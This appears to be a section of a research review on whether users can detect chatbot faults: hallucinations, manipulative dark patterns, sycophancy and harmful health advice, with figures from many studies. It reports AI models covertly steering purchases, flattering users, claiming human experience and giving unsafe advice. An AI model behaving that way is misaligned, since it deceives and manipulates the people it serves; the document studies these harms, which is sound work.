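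Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. Nearly two-thirds of the people who opened a page still gave the wrong answer.

Afterwards, 45 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when the linked sources differed from its answer. They were describing source contradiction, although nobody had asked them to name the fault. Another 29 wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no sources. A missing link is a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is false, let alone invented.

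### What users do with the text in front of them

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 US adults to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. Participants did not have to search for the sources themselves. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. For example, one article described a study that used camera traps, and the wrong version replaced these with drones with thermal cameras.

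One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant to the answer, and the last saw only a language model's explanation.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |

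The second and third rows follow from two published figures: accuracy, and the share of answers participants accepted as correct. Accuracy counts right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected. Acceptance counts right answers accepted plus wrong answers accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers, and with 30% of answers wrong this gives

detection rate = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

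For the explanation group that is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6 = 0.405.

Participants who read explanations missed most of the errors, but the three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, because 70% of the answers were right and the explanation group accepted almost all of those. That group was also as confident as the other two.

The groups did about equally well on simple facts, such as a study's location. On answers that summarised several points, such as the main finding, readers made significantly better judgements with the full article than with the explanation. These answers require readers to compare the most text.

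Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Sometimes the model objected to a wrong answer anyway. An explanation from a system instructed to find mistakes might have done less damage.

Participants could only choose a tick or a cross. The drones conflict with the article, and the model had also made them up on request, so a cross could mean that a participant saw a contradiction or an invention. The study measures how well people notice a conflict with a source, but not what they would call it.

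### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

Wrong explanations from earlier models also swayed people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Without help, participants judged 59% of the claims correctly. This rose to 73% when they were given ten Wikipedia passages and to 74% when they were given an explanation by GPT-3.5. They took one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages.

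The explanations were wrong for about a fifth of the claims. On those, participants were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people with the passages. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

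Si and colleagues also tried showing an argument for each claim next to one against it. This reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but overall accuracy was no better than with the passages alone. The arguments could be very weak. One was that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the statement that it has more than 13.

A reader can catch that mistake without opening any source, since 14 is more than 13. Three of the twelve wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' study also contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil, which put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. Participants accepted 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

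### Why a null result doesn't prove inability

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* that "humans cannot reliably detect hallucinations". They had 29 university students watch simulated rescue workers move through a grid of rooms. The students read explanations of the moves, for example that an engineer was heading south to reach a room with rubble, and marked anything factually wrong or illogical.

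Zhang and colleagues then tested whether participants were more likely to mark an explanation as containing a hallucination when it really did. The odds of marking it were 1.62 times as high when it did, but the association was not statistically significant. The researchers took this as evidence that participants could not detect hallucinations.

But the estimate is very imprecise. The log odds ratio was 0.482 with a standard error of 0.942, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −1.36 to 2.33. This corresponds to an odds ratio between 0.26 and 10.3.

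To see how wide this is, suppose participants wrongly marked 20% of the sound explanations:

| Odds ratio | Share of hallucinated explanations marked |
|---|---|
| 0.26 (lower limit) | 6% |
| 1.62 (estimate) | 29% |
| 10.3 (upper limit) | 72% |

The data are compatible with participants doing worse than chance at this task and with their being good at it. Showing that they couldn't do it would require the whole interval to lie close to 1. An interval from 0.8 to 1.25, for example, would need a standard error of about 0.11. That would take roughly 70 times as much data, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

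The follow-up interviews may be more informative than the test. Some participants acknowledged that an explanation didn't fit the worker's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true under another strategy. In any study that only counted complaints, these participants would seem to have missed the mismatch.

### Highlighting doubtful and supported passages

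If comparison is slow and explanations mislead, an interface could at least mark the passages worth checking. *HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at this, sends each ChatGPT answer back to the same model (GPT-3.5) with instructions to act as an independent fact checker. It then highlights whatever the model lists as a factual error or a subjective statement.

The researchers tried HILL on 128 questions. ChatGPT got 38 wrong, and HILL marked something in 24 of those answers (63%). It also marked something in 28 of the 90 correct answers (31%), so fewer than half of the marked answers were wrong.

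The evidence from users is thin. Nine people tried prototypes, 17 filled in a survey and five gave interviews after watching videos of the system. In the survey, people were less critical of statements that HILL presented as facts than of ChatGPT's (3.76 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale). Leiser and colleagues recognise the risk that users may trust a false passage that HILL has failed to mark. They did not measure whether the highlighting changed what people believed or did.

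HILL's highlighting doesn't separate invention from contradiction, and its link check helps only with invention. HILL asks ChatGPT for web addresses that support the answer and shows only those that open, which removed about half of them in early trials. But it doesn't test whether the page agrees with the answer, and every working link raises the confidence score that the user sees. In the deposit example, the charity's page would make "60 days" look more reliable.

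The opposite approach is to show users the passages that are supposed to support an answer. The three paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues are a simple version of this. The group that saw them caught the most errors but also rejected more correct answers than any other group, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out information needed to confirm those answers.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked participants to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. Information about the answers' sources, factual grounding or coverage helped participants pick the better one. But their choices also depended on how clear and actionable an answer was and on what they already knew.

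### How well trained people agree on the kind of error

Researchers who build test collections need people to sort errors by kind, and many report how well those people agree. Annotators agree most when someone else has already checked the facts. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared 17 models' answers with verified answers and evidence. They separated hallucinations from ordinary errors, which the study defined as wrong answers given with some sign of doubt, and reached a Cohen's kappa between 0.94 and 0.98.

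For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), trained native speakers compared an original text with an altered version and labelled the type of hallucination, with an average kappa of 0.83. In *TofuEval* (2024), professional linguists assigned error types to summary sentences that other annotators had already marked as inconsistent, with explanations. The linguists reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78, but only after four practice rounds, two of which were used to settle the list of types.

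People agree less when they have to find the errors themselves. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024), two linguists marked the parts of summaries that conflicted with a dialogue or lacked evidence in it, and their markings matched with an F1 of 67%. One expert then assigned the error types alone, so agreement on type wasn't measured. The two medical experts who checked patient summaries agreed on only 54% of annotations for the doctors' texts and 59% for the models'.

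Borderline cases lower agreement further. *FaithBench* (2024) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Its annotators reached 0.75 on summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly inconsistent with the source, but 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable ones. All these figures come from different tasks and measures, so small differences between them mean little.

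Laypeople have less practice and usually no verified evidence. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers relabelled texts for consistency with their sources and agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict. Their figures are not directly comparable with the experts', because the experts worked on harder cases. The workers also only had to say whether a text was consistent, which is simpler than naming the kind of error.

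In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) came closest to having lay users label errors by type. They developed ten categories with the help of crowd workers and used the categories to label news-style paragraphs written by people and by language models. The workers had one to two hours of training and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on a test, so they were not quite ordinary users.

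None of the ten categories is "fabrication". "Off-Prompt" includes text that contradicts the opening sentence the model had to continue. "Encyclopedic" is for claims the worker knows are wrong, and "Needs Google" is for claims the worker would have to look up, such as that an artist named Jose Celana lives in Pensacola. The choice between these last two depends partly on what the worker knows. One of the examples, "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau", is an obvious error to some people, but others would have to look it up.

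"Needs Google" was most common in the paragraphs written by people, which came from real news articles. If users reported everything they couldn't verify as made up, they would report those paragraphs more often than the ones written by the language models in that study.

No published study has directly asked ordinary users whether a faulty answer was invented or contradicted its source. It wouldn't be hard for researchers to plant both kinds of error in answers with citations, give half of the participants the cited pages, and ask everyone to name the fault and say what they had checked. Asking what they had checked may be more useful, since a user who replies "I opened the page and it says 14 days" has identified a source contradiction even if they call the error made up.

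## Recognising manipulation

A tenant can catch a false notice period by checking the lease or running a search. Those checks don't help with "Clever tenants sign today", which contradicts nothing in the lease and contains no invented law or document. The tenant has to judge how the chatbot is steering their decision, and the steering may be spread across several sentences.

### When every sentence is true

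Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot to compare two flats. It writes three warm sentences about the first one's light, view and quiet neighbours, and one about the second: "Two rooms, third floor." All of this may be true. The fault is what the chatbot left out about the second flat, and the answer gives no sign that anything is missing.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told language models to promote certain books to shoppers. The models' descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats to the other books and 42 points more likely to give them a perfunctory description. They rarely made outright false claims, and did so only 3 points more often for sponsored books. Shoppers were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the model had undersold the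 alternatives, but this is a correlation, and the shopper's own remarks may have influenced both the model's descriptions and the shopper's choice.

Selected examples can mislead people even when nobody is trying to sell them anything. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a rule about numbers from example sequences. The rule was that the numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then receives 4, 6, 8 and 10, 12, 14 has seen only correct examples, but they also fit the wrong guess. When an ordinary GPT chatbot supplied the examples, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples were random sequences of even numbers.

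Users can detect some faults only by comparing conversations. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one quarrel from both sides. In 25% of the pairs, the model told each side that it was not in the wrong. Each person in such a quarrel would see only one reply, which could seem fair. To discover the problem, they would have to retell the story from the other person's side.

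### An experiment with scripted manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a program that reads a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about the five dark patterns listed earlier. It appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat and barks when it detects a pattern. To test it, they had 150 US adults plan a week in Paris and then research the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation.

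Each participant received 28 replies from GPT-4o. The researchers had scripted ten of these to be manipulative, two for each tactic, and left the wording to the model. After each manipulative reply, the participant made a choice that showed whether they went along with it. They could also click a small flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

| Tactic | Example from the script | Flagged | Went along |
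|---|---|---|---|
| Implied human experience | "I still remember the smell of the bread" | 14.0% | 73.3% |
| Brand bias | Two or three warm sentences on one hotel, "a boutique gem", and one plain sentence on its rival | 7.3% | 29.3% |
| Sycophancy | "That's a really smart way to approach it", followed by a suggestion | 4.0% | 77.0% |
| Sneaking | A topic the user never raised, presented as if it followed from their question | 2.0% | 68.0% |
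| Harmful generation | Advice to put internal threads and client names in the presentation | 2.0% | 60.0% |

(The 7.3% follows from the other published percentages. The 60.0% is probably too low, because harmful generation came last in each task and the researchers counted 54 unanswered choices as refusals.)

Of the 150 participants, 120 (80%) flagged none of their ten manipulative messages. The published averages work out to 88 flags on 1,500 such messages, or about 6%.

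The researchers had divided the participants into five groups of 30:

| Group | Flagged | Went along |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message oneself | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that the user could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

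The briefed groups flagged nearly three times as often as the group without help, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Flagging varied a lot from person to person, and a rough 95% interval for the gain from the plain briefing runs from −2 to +14 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either a useful improvement or none. Even with a briefing, participants left about nine in ten manipulative messages unflagged.

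### What the flag button measured

People can notice manipulation without flagging it, so these figures don't show that they overlook 94% of it. In the groups that received warnings, whenever the dog barked, it displayed the name of the suspected tactic and a question about the reply. Participants in the last group also had to type an answer before they could continue. They had the most reason to know which messages were suspect but flagged the fewest, presumably because they saw no point in flagging a message the program had just warned them about.

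A click shows that someone noticed a problem and thought it worth flagging. The manipulations were mild enough that many people could have noticed one and moved on without flagging it. A compliment on their taste does a holidaymaker no harm, and the Paris example of harmful generation encouraged the user to eat rich food because they were on holiday. Only the briefed groups had read definitions of the five tactics beforehand, so others may not have known that a compliment could count as a dark pattern.

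Participants also weren't asked what was wrong when they pressed the button. Someone who flagged the remark about the smell of bread may have objected to a machine claiming a memory, or just found the sentence odd. So the experiment measures how often users report manipulation during a task, but not whether they would have named the tactic correctly.

### What two coders saw in the same messages

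Two of the researchers did name the tactics. They independently read a random sample of 150 replies without knowing which ones the script had made manipulative. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 scripted replies (88%) and in 2 of the 99 neutral ones (2%). GPT-4o may have failed to follow the script in some of the scripted replies where they found none.

The coders agreed on category with a kappa of 0.77. This figure counts "no dark pattern" as a category, so it reflects both whether they noticed manipulation and which tactic they named. In the published numbers, both coders saw manipulation in the same 40 replies and chose the same tactic for 36 of them. Most of their disagreement was about whether a reply was manipulative at all. They had the most difficulty with sneaking, and one of them recognised only five of its eight instances.

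Comparing the coders' 88% with the participants' 6% as a measure of skill would be unfair. The coders were the study's two lead authors, so they knew the tactics thoroughly. They had to judge every reply, saw each one with only the user's preceding message, and were not planning a holiday at the same time, as the participants were. Asking lay users the same question would give a fairer comparison.

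Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, came closer to doing that. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, nearly all regular chatbot users, about 11 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply contained a dark pattern and the other answered the same request without it. The researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

Of the 34 participants, 31 objected to a reply that answered a question about bedtime lighting and then recommended lamps with prices. Only 17 objected to excessive flattery, and 19 to a needlessly long answer. These counts for single tactics are more reliable than the paper's overall figures, which are inconsistent: it gives a recognition rate of 82.9% but also an average of 7.5 patterns out of 11, which is 68%. The rates are far higher than the flagging rates in the Paris experiment, as expected when an interviewer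 asks directly and participants can compare the reply with a version without the manipulation. There are no false alarm rates, so the results don't show how readily the same people would have objected to a harmless reply.

Participants sometimes questioned the first reply only after reading the second version. In one scenario, the chatbot congratulated a user on giving up their medication. One participant found the praise "heart-warming", then read the more cautious reply and wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" Outside an experiment, users normally get only one reply, so they can't make this comparison.

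It was harder to assess whether participants could name the tactic. Some put a reply in a different category from the researchers or thought it fitted several, and Shi and colleagues counted these answers as recognition if the person could explain what felt manipulative. Another participant said that a chatbot's prying question "crossed a line" and made them uncomfortable, but wouldn't call it manipulative. That person had noticed the fault, but if given a report form might well have filed it under privacy or not reported it at all.

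### Changing a choice without raising a flag

In the Paris experiment, only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people went along with the chatbot, from 71.7% to 53.7%. It barely changed flagging. When participants later rated how present dark patterns had been, the warned group's average was no higher than that of the group without help (3.1 against 3.5 out of 7). Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes.

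The flags are weak support for this, because the warnings had already pointed out the suspect messages. The ratings are harder to dismiss. People who had seen about 13 warnings each didn't think they had encountered more manipulation than people who had seen none. Perhaps they discounted the dog's warnings, about a third of which came on replies that the script had left neutral.

The comparison across tactics doesn't show that people who recognised manipulation went along with it anyway. Participants flagged claims of human experience more often than any other tactic, and went along with the accompanying suggestions 73% of the time. But of the 300 messages with such claims, they flagged 42 and refused the suggestion in about 80, so everyone who flagged a message could also have refused its suggestion.

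It is also unclear how much manipulation contributed to participants going along with suggestions. They accepted 77% of suggestions after a compliment, but some of those were presumably good, and measuring the effect of the flattery would require the acceptance rate for the same suggestions without the compliment. The drop to 53.7% could likewise partly reflect participants becoming wary of all suggestions, including useful ones.

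The hotel choice is better evidence, because the chatbot was promoting the worse option. Participants could look up the two hotels' Google ratings and prices, and the one it praised was rated lower and cost more. Of the 30 people in each group, 15 chose that hotel without help, compared with 4 who had dismissable warnings. The overall reduction remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the groups were too small to estimate its size precisely. The group that had to write replies fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment doesn't show that making people stop and write weakens a warning.

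### Noticing the steering and following it anyway

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) studied both whether people noticed a shopping assistant's bias and which book they chose. They had 528 people in the UK spend ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one book subtly without lying. Participants then chose the book they would want to buy.

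About 36% of participants would have chosen a different book if the assistant had favoured the other one. When the researchers asked whether the assistant had tried to influence them, 61% said yes, and 96% of those correctly named the book it favoured. The assistant still influenced the choices of participants who noticed the attempt. The effect seemed somewhat stronger on those who hadn't, but the difference was inconclusive.

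The 61% is a generous estimate of how many people would notice in a shop, because participants were told that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they could earn a £2 bonus for a correct answer. The assistant steered everybody, so "yes" was always correct and the study has no false alarm rate. Nearly everyone who said yes could also name the favoured book, which is better evidence that they had noticed the steering.

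Salvi and colleagues gave no such hint to most of their 2,012 US participants, all regular e-book readers. Each person picked a title from a catalogue of about 5,500, using a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books it had favoured. The last column gives the share of the books participants named that were sponsored, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero.

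| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a prior warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

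Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. As with the two coders, the main obstacle was noticing a problem, and most people who did notice could identify where it was.

The labels roughly doubled identification, but the fall in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, was not statistically significant. Strangely, people who had seen the word "Sponsored" beside a book often failed to identify the promotion afterwards. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that a promotion the system had declared didn't count as bias, in which case the question partly measured what people mean by "bias".

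People follow advice they know to be slanted partly because noticing the slant doesn't supply the missing information. A shopper who realises that the assistant is underselling *Norwegian Wood* still doesn't know what it left out. People may also lose nothing by following the advice. Werner and colleagues chose two books with similar ratings and prices, and Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so a sponsored book was as likely to be good as any other. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

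Someone who notices the steering and buys the promoted novel anyway may therefore have diagnosed the fault correctly. The Paris hotel case tests resistance better, because the steering led to a worse and more expensive room. Neither book study could show whether people who notice the steering also reject it when following it would leave them worse off.

### Telling agreement from sycophancy

Users can usually tell when a chatbot agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) relied on this, using participants' perceptions to help confirm that its affirming and neutral chatbots behaved as intended. Recognising sycophancy is harder because agreement is sycophantic only if it is unwarranted. To judge that, users need an independent view of the matter, and people often ask for advice because they don't have one.

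Sycophancy can look like disagreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong." A chatbot that insists they did nothing wrong contradicts them but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those with the sycophantic version were more convinced afterwards that they had been right. They also rated its answers 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

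In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a chatbot set up to disagree is slanted too, but these users' complaints of bias would have pointed developers only to the disagreeable chatbots.

Users may also fail to notice when a chatbot is more sycophantic than usual. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the unmodified model and two deliberately sycophantic versions about equally on respect, trust and satisfaction. They rated the fourth version, which was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, lower on respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the unmodified model.

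Yet the versions behaved very differently in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the unmodified model 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. The participants never saw that test and were discussing matters of opinion, so they had little chance to observe the difference. The researchers did not ask them whether the chatbot was sycophantic. They also did not separate agreement from tone, so the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower for seeming cold. The ratings do show that a developer would not have spotted the worst version from a satisfaction score.

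*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected accounts from people who had noticed ChatGPT flattering them. Many recognised the flattery from openings such as "Perfect" or "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others tested the chatbot on something they could judge for themselves, such as their own writing, or compared its answer with another model, a search engine or a book. These accounts show which methods can work but not how often, because they exclude people who never noticed the flattery.

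Praise is also an incomplete guide to manipulation. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, validation explained why people enjoyed talking to the chatbot, while one-sided facts explained why their views became more extreme. A user who watches for phrases like "Fantastic question!" may therefore miss the one-sided facts. If a developer removed the compliments without changing how the chatbot selects facts, the easiest sign would disappear, but much of the influence could remain. Users are more likely to notice the one-sidedness if they compare answers or ask for the case against their own view.

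Users may not notice sycophancy even when they can compare two chatbots. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. When asked afterwards to compare them, 12 said they had noticed no difference. Others noticed a difference in the results but attributed it to their own behaviour. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another believed it had offered no alternative ideas because their questions hadn't been open-ended enough. Users who blame themselves in this way see no fault in the chatbot to report.

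## Judging whether an answer is harmful

A tenant needs no expertise to see that "You can ignore the warning about the gas alarm" is dangerous, because most people know what a gas alarm is for. Insults and slurs are just as easy to spot. But if a parent asks how much medicine to give a feverish toddler and gets the adult dose, the dose looks like any other number, and the parent can't see the danger until they find out that it is wrong.

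### Visible harm and where to draw the line

People who read the same chatbot reply disagree about whether it is bad enough to count as unsafe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected judgements of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 people in the United States and excluded 19 for careless work, which left 104 raters who each judged every conversation. A rater's verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political stances and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand.

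Trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the lay majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. If the experts called half of the conversations unsafe, which is roughly what the sampling aimed for, then the lay majority caught 40% of the unsafe conversations and flagged 8% of the safe ones, and kappa would be 0.32.

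One explanation is rater error. The task took about 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes per conversation, and people who answer thousands of similar questions will miss things. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but these checks catch only the worst cases.

The other explanation is that the raters saw what the experts saw and judged it differently. One question was whether the conversation incited hatred, and someone can understand a joke about an ethnic group but think it falls short of incitement. The experts in this study also wrote the guidelines for raters, so their labels partly reflect company policy. Taking those labels as the truth treats every difference in values as a lay rater's mistake. A majority vote also hides disagreement, since a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters found unsafe still counts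 as safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from error needs more work.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds unclear rules as a possible cause. A ban on "offensive language", for instance, doesn't specify whether a chatbot may quote such language for educational purposes. Raters can also misunderstand the task, for example by marking a harmless reply as unsafe because the user's request was offensive. Errors call for better rater training, ambiguous rules for clearer wording, and differences in values for a discussion of whose views should count.

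Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal the cause, because people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead fitted a simple statistical model to each rater's labels to find which subjects in a text, such as weapons or drugs, made that person more likely to choose "unsafe". In the DICES data, they found both misread instructions and consistent differences between demographic groups. A consistent difference is hard to explain by carelessness, but two groups could still have read the same instruction differently. The researchers concede that the boundary between ambiguity and values is often unclear.

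Personal background seems to explain only a little of the disagreement about what is harmful. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). They disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper part of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings, while participants who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Yet these and the other measured traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. Some of the remaining variation presumably comes from carelessness, and some may come from values the questionnaires didn't capture.

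People can also agree on which harms are worse and still disagree on whether a given answer is harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four annotators ranked the categories of harm almost identically. But their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, and each gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience of disability. When they labeled chatbot answers simply as harmful or safe, their average kappa was only 0.31, as one would expect if their thresholds differed. If one person calls anything rated 2 or more harmful and another starts at 4, they will disagree about an answer they both rate 3.

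People who rate content as more harmful aren't necessarily more accurate. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text targeted with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. If the targeted group's view is the standard, outsiders underestimated the harm in content about Asian people and overestimated it in content about the other groups.

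Trained professionals also disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health responses for Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most damage. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A lay user who disagrees with one of them may well agree with another.

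Researchers could learn more by showing raters some of the same conversations again a few weeks later. Raters who reverse their verdict were probably careless or unsure the first time, while those who repeat it and can explain what they count as harmful have judged the answer by a different standard.

### Harm that takes expertise to see

Differences in values matter much less when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, because nearly everyone who knew the dose's effects would call the recommendation harmful.

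Such answers have not been rare. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians evaluated four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients and judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama 3. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four countries of the Global South. Of 128 risky conversations, 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice. This category includes missing safety warnings and advice that is unsafe for the particular patient, such as an infant. In the infant's case, a parent could confirm every sentence of the answer in a reference book for adults and still be misled.

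Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether laypeople would notice. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians then rated the AI answers for accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them, and imagined that they were the patient:

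| | Doctor's answer | High-accuracy AI answer | Low-accuracy AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek further medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. They trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors', and their willingness to follow an answer did not differ significantly among the three kinds.

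One of the questions shows why harm is hard to judge. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". To someone without medical training, GPT-3's answer could easily sound more careful than the doctor's.

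The results are weaker evidence that people trust dangerous advice than they first appear. An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" if most of the physicians answered "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so the category includes doubtful answers as well as harmful ones. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants also found the doctors' answers, some full of typing errors, harder to understand, which may have lowered those answers' scores.

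Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got more encouraging results. They asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice on five health complaints. One of the three answers for each complaint was wrong:

| Wrong advice about | Judged inaccurate | Neutral | Judged accurate | Would follow it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 23% | 36% | 3.71 |
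| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% | 3.75 |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% | 2.87 |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% | 2.54 |
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% | 2.44 |

Overall, participants caught 58% of the wrong answers and rejected 14% of the accurate ones. They were less willing to follow the wrong advice than any of the accurate advice, which scored between 4.30 and 5.94 for willingness.

The errors were probably easier to notice than those in Shekar and colleagues' study. The wrong advice on heartburn was to "just ignore it" because heartburn is "never dangerous", a claim broad enough to make most people suspicious. Participants also saw the answers in a fixed order, with the wrong one between two accurate ones about the same complaint. Anyone who had just read that chest pain might be a heart attack had a reason to doubt a more relaxed second answer. (The researchers, not clinicians,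 decided which answers were accurate.)

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the wrong answers about chest pain and headache tied for the lowest detection rate. The chest pain result doesn't support their suggestion that false reassurance is easier to detect for conditions widely known to be risky. The wording may matter more than the complaint. Both of these answers were tentative, with the headache one blaming "probably just eye strain or dehydration", while the other three were confident. A cautious tone may make bad advice sound more reasonable, but the study had only one wrong answer per complaint, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the complaint.

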